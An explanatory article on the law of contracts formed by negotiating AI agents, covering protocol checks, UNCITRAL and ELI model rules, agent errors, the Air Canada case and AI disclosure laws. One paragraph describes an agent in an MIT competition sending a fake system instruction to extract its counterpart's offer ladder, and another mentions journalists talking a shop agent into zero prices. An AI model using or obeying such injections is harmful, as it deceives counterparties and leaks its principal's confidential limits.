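Albayaydh and Zhao propose a way to check the negotiation as well as the payment. They turn two classical procedures, alternating offers and a sealed-bid auction, into rules for Agent2Agent messages. Each message must be an offer, counteroffer, acceptance, rejection or disclosure, and must come in turn. A program checks each message and repairs any that break the rules before the other side receives them.

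The test used two models and 30 negotiations per condition. With the fixed procedure, all negotiations ended in a deal, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation, a difference of only one or two negotiations per model. Adding the checking program made the results more consistent for both models.

In the auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. This rule doesn't guarantee exact bids, however. One model bid its true value every time, while the other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. In a third task, dividing goods among three parties, the agents succeeded only 4.2% of the time.

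The checking program also needs information that negotiators like to keep secret. To confirm that a contract at €90 is better for both sides than no deal, it would need the buyer's limit of €100 and the supplier's limit of €80. Both companies would have to trust whoever runs the program, or each would have to run its own check and report only whether the contract passed.

### When two programs make a contract

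A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and an intention to be bound, but US statutes allow software to form one even though it may not be able to intend anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person saw the terms. New York has its own statute. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract only because software made it, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to the party to be bound.

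The 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting* is a newer template for national laws from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 5 protects contracts that no person reviewed. Article 6 allows terms that depend on changing data, such as a price tied to a steel index. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under Article 10, using such a system does not excuse breaking other laws, which would include competition law.

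Under these rules, software can make a contract, but a court may still have to decide whether a particular conversation created one. Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "€90 works for us if we can sort out the volume." This could be an acceptance with one detail missing or a step in the talks. Courts usually ask how a reasonable person on the other side would have understood the message. A company can avoid most such disputes by stating at the start that nothing is binding until both sides confirm the same final terms.

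### Mistakes and deals beyond the mandate

A company usually can't escape a contract by showing that its agent broke a private instruction. If the buyer's agent agrees to €105 a part despite its limit of €100, the buyer is usually still bound, because the supplier had no way of knowing about the limit. Similarly, a human purchasing manager who exceeds a secret limit generally still binds her company if it led the supplier to believe that she could sign. The buyer would be better protected if it told suppliers that contracts above a certain size or length need a manager's signature, which it could do without revealing its reservation price.

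Under the Model Law's optional Article 8, a supplier can't rely on what the buyer's agent did if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. Suppose the agent orders 10,000 parts instead of 1,000. A supplier that has delivered about 1,000 a year for five years should notice the error, but a new supplier might think it has won a large customer. The same mistake may therefore bind the buyer in a first deal but not in a long relationship.

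Prompt injection fits these conditions less well. MIT Sloan reports that in the MIT competition, "Inject+Voss" sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, Inject+Voss asked the agent to list its offers from first to final and assured the agent that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. A supplier that did this would certainly know that the buyer didn't expect the result. But injection is a well-known risk, so the supplier could argue that the buyer should have expected it, and the first condition might not be met. The buyer would have a better chance under ordinary fraud law, because the supplier lied in its message.

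The best-known court case on mistaken deals between programs comes from Singapore. In 2017, a fault on the trading platform Quoine led programs to trade the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That made sense because the program followed fixed rules. With a language model, nobody writes down in advance how the agent will respond to an absurd offer, so a court would need another way to decide what the company knew.

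Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle such questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer draft clauses for this. The draft comes from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, and the institute has not yet adopted it. By default, whoever uses an agent bears the legal effects of its actions, but the parties can make an exception for "unexpected outcomes". The draft has three definitions of that term, which lead to different results:

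| An outcome is unexpected if the agent | The agent pays €105 despite a private limit of €100 | The agent orders 10,000 parts instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes outside the parameters or purposes in the shared contract | Only if the contract sets a lower maximum price | Only if the contract limits the quantity |
| Does something the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably not | Probably |
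| Departs from the settings its user chose in line with the contract | Yes | Yes, if the user set a limit |

The third definition protects the buyer most, but leaves the supplier unsure whether it has a deal. A buyer that regrets a contract could cite a limit the supplier never saw. To prove the limit existed, the buyer would have to show its log, and the supplier would then know the buyer's reservation price when they negotiate next year. The second definition seems fairer, though the parties may disagree about what was reasonable.

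In one version of the clauses, a party that wants to escape an unexpected outcome has to tell the other side promptly, or it stays bound. Prompt notice matters because the supplier may order steel within minutes of the agreement. If the buyer's manager reads the log once a month, the buyer could lose its right to object before she knows about the problem.

The draft also lets the parties list the systems they may use. If the list names a particular model and the buyer upgrades without updating the list, the buyer may breach the contract or have to compensate the supplier for any loss. Listing required functions instead of product names would leave more room for upgrades.

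### The Air Canada ruling and the company behind the software

A company also answers for what its software tells people outside negotiations. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to pay.

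In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page of the site was more reliable than another.

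The ruling is narrow. The tribunal found that the airline had negligently given false information, not that the chatbot had agreed to a contract, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. A customer who had tricked the chatbot would have had a much weaker case, because he could not have reasonably relied on its answer. The journalists who persuaded Claudius to set every price to zero would have had trouble enforcing those prices.

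Since then, a US case has tested whether the vendor of an AI system can also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. This was an early decision about hiring law, and the legal agent was the vendor, not its software. But it suggests that a vendor may take on legal duties when it performs a task its customers would otherwise do themselves.

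After an ordinary bad deal, the company's claim against its software vendor depends mainly on their contract, which usually limits what the vendor has to pay. A revised EU directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a buyer that overpaid for parts. Revilla and Saenz advise companies to set up procedures for reviewing and correcting AI mistakes, because the company remains responsible for them.

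### When a person must be told

The EU has the broadest AI disclosure rule. Article 50 of its AI Act, which sets August 2026 as the starting date, requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The rule isn't limited to consumers, so it would cover a supplier's sales manager chatting with the buyer's agent. It wouldn't apply if the supplier also used an agent and no person took part.

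US disclosure rules vary by state. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to mislead them into a purchase or sale. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if they might otherwise take it for a human. Utah requires disclosure in some transactions if a consumer asks, and in some sensitive conversations with licensed professionals even if no one asks. Laws that protect consumers don't necessarily help a business that sells parts to another business.

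The UK has relied mainly on general consumer law, which forbids misleading statements and omissions that would affect a customer's decision. Whether hiding an AI breaks that rule depends on the situation. A shopper who reveals her budget to an AI she thinks is a sympathetic salesperson would have a stronger complaint than one who pays a posted price.

The UN's Model Law leaves it to other laws whether a company must disclose that it is negotiating through an AI, so two companies may have to agree on disclosure themselves. Revilla and Saenz recommend that they do, and that they explain how the AI will use each other's data. A company has a financial reason to stay silent, since people offered players labelled "AI" worse terms in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment. But in a contract that comes up for renewal every year, the supplier will probably find out that the buyer used an AI, and may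 then wonder what else the buyer has hidden.

Telling people that an AI is involved does not always satisfy the law. Revilla and Saenz point out that European rules require human oversight of some sensitive decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. EU data protection law generally restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on individuals, with exceptions, including for some contracts. An agent that sets a candidate's salary may fall under these rules, while one that buys parts from a company normally won't. The UK relaxed its version in 2025 but kept people's right to contest such decisions and have a person step in.

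### Does existing law suffice?

The case for leaving the law alone is that it has long recognised automated contracts. According to a United Nations paper, a 2005 convention recognised them, and some countries had done so well before. On this view, an agent is a tool, and whoever uses it answers for the result, just as a company answers for an email sent from its account. The Air Canada case was decided without any special law on AI. This rule also gives companies a reason to test their agents and set limits, because they can't pass the loss to a counterpart who did nothing wrong.

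Kern argues that UNCITRAL's earlier texts don't deal with AI that acts autonomously. Part of the difficulty is that several legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. When two language models agree on an absurd price, the people on both sides may have known nothing until the contract existed. Treating the AI as a tool settles who is bound, but not whose knowledge counts when one side claims that the other exploited a mistake.

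AI negotiators also differ from human representatives when the principal suffers the loss. A broker who secretly favours the other side breaches a duty of loyalty, and the client can sue. Software can't owe such a duty or pay damages, so the user has to find a company that owed her one, and the developer may disclaim the duty in its terms of service. Rules about contract formation don't fill this gap, but Stanford HAI's proposed duty of loyalty for developers and deployers would.

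Speed makes mistakes more expensive but doesn't raise a new legal question. If an agent misreads a discount and loses €500 on each of 2,000 simultaneous contracts, the company has lost €1 million before a manager checks the log. The company could have prevented most of this loss with a spending cap, so it seems right for the company to bear it. Someone who uses a shopping agent is in a different position because she can't inspect the software and has to rely on whatever limits the seller offers.

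A law could also give both sides a short time, perhaps an hour, to cancel a contract that no person has reviewed. Such a short delay would matter little in a supply contract that runs for a year. But a buyer's agent could then sign with ten suppliers, cancel nine contracts and keep the cheapest, while each supplier held stock for it. Requiring the party that cancels to show an actual error would prevent this, but it would bring back the dispute over which errors count. Companies with a continuing relationship can define those errors in their framework contract, as the European Law Institute's draft suggests. Strangers making a single deal have no such contract, so they depend more on the general law.
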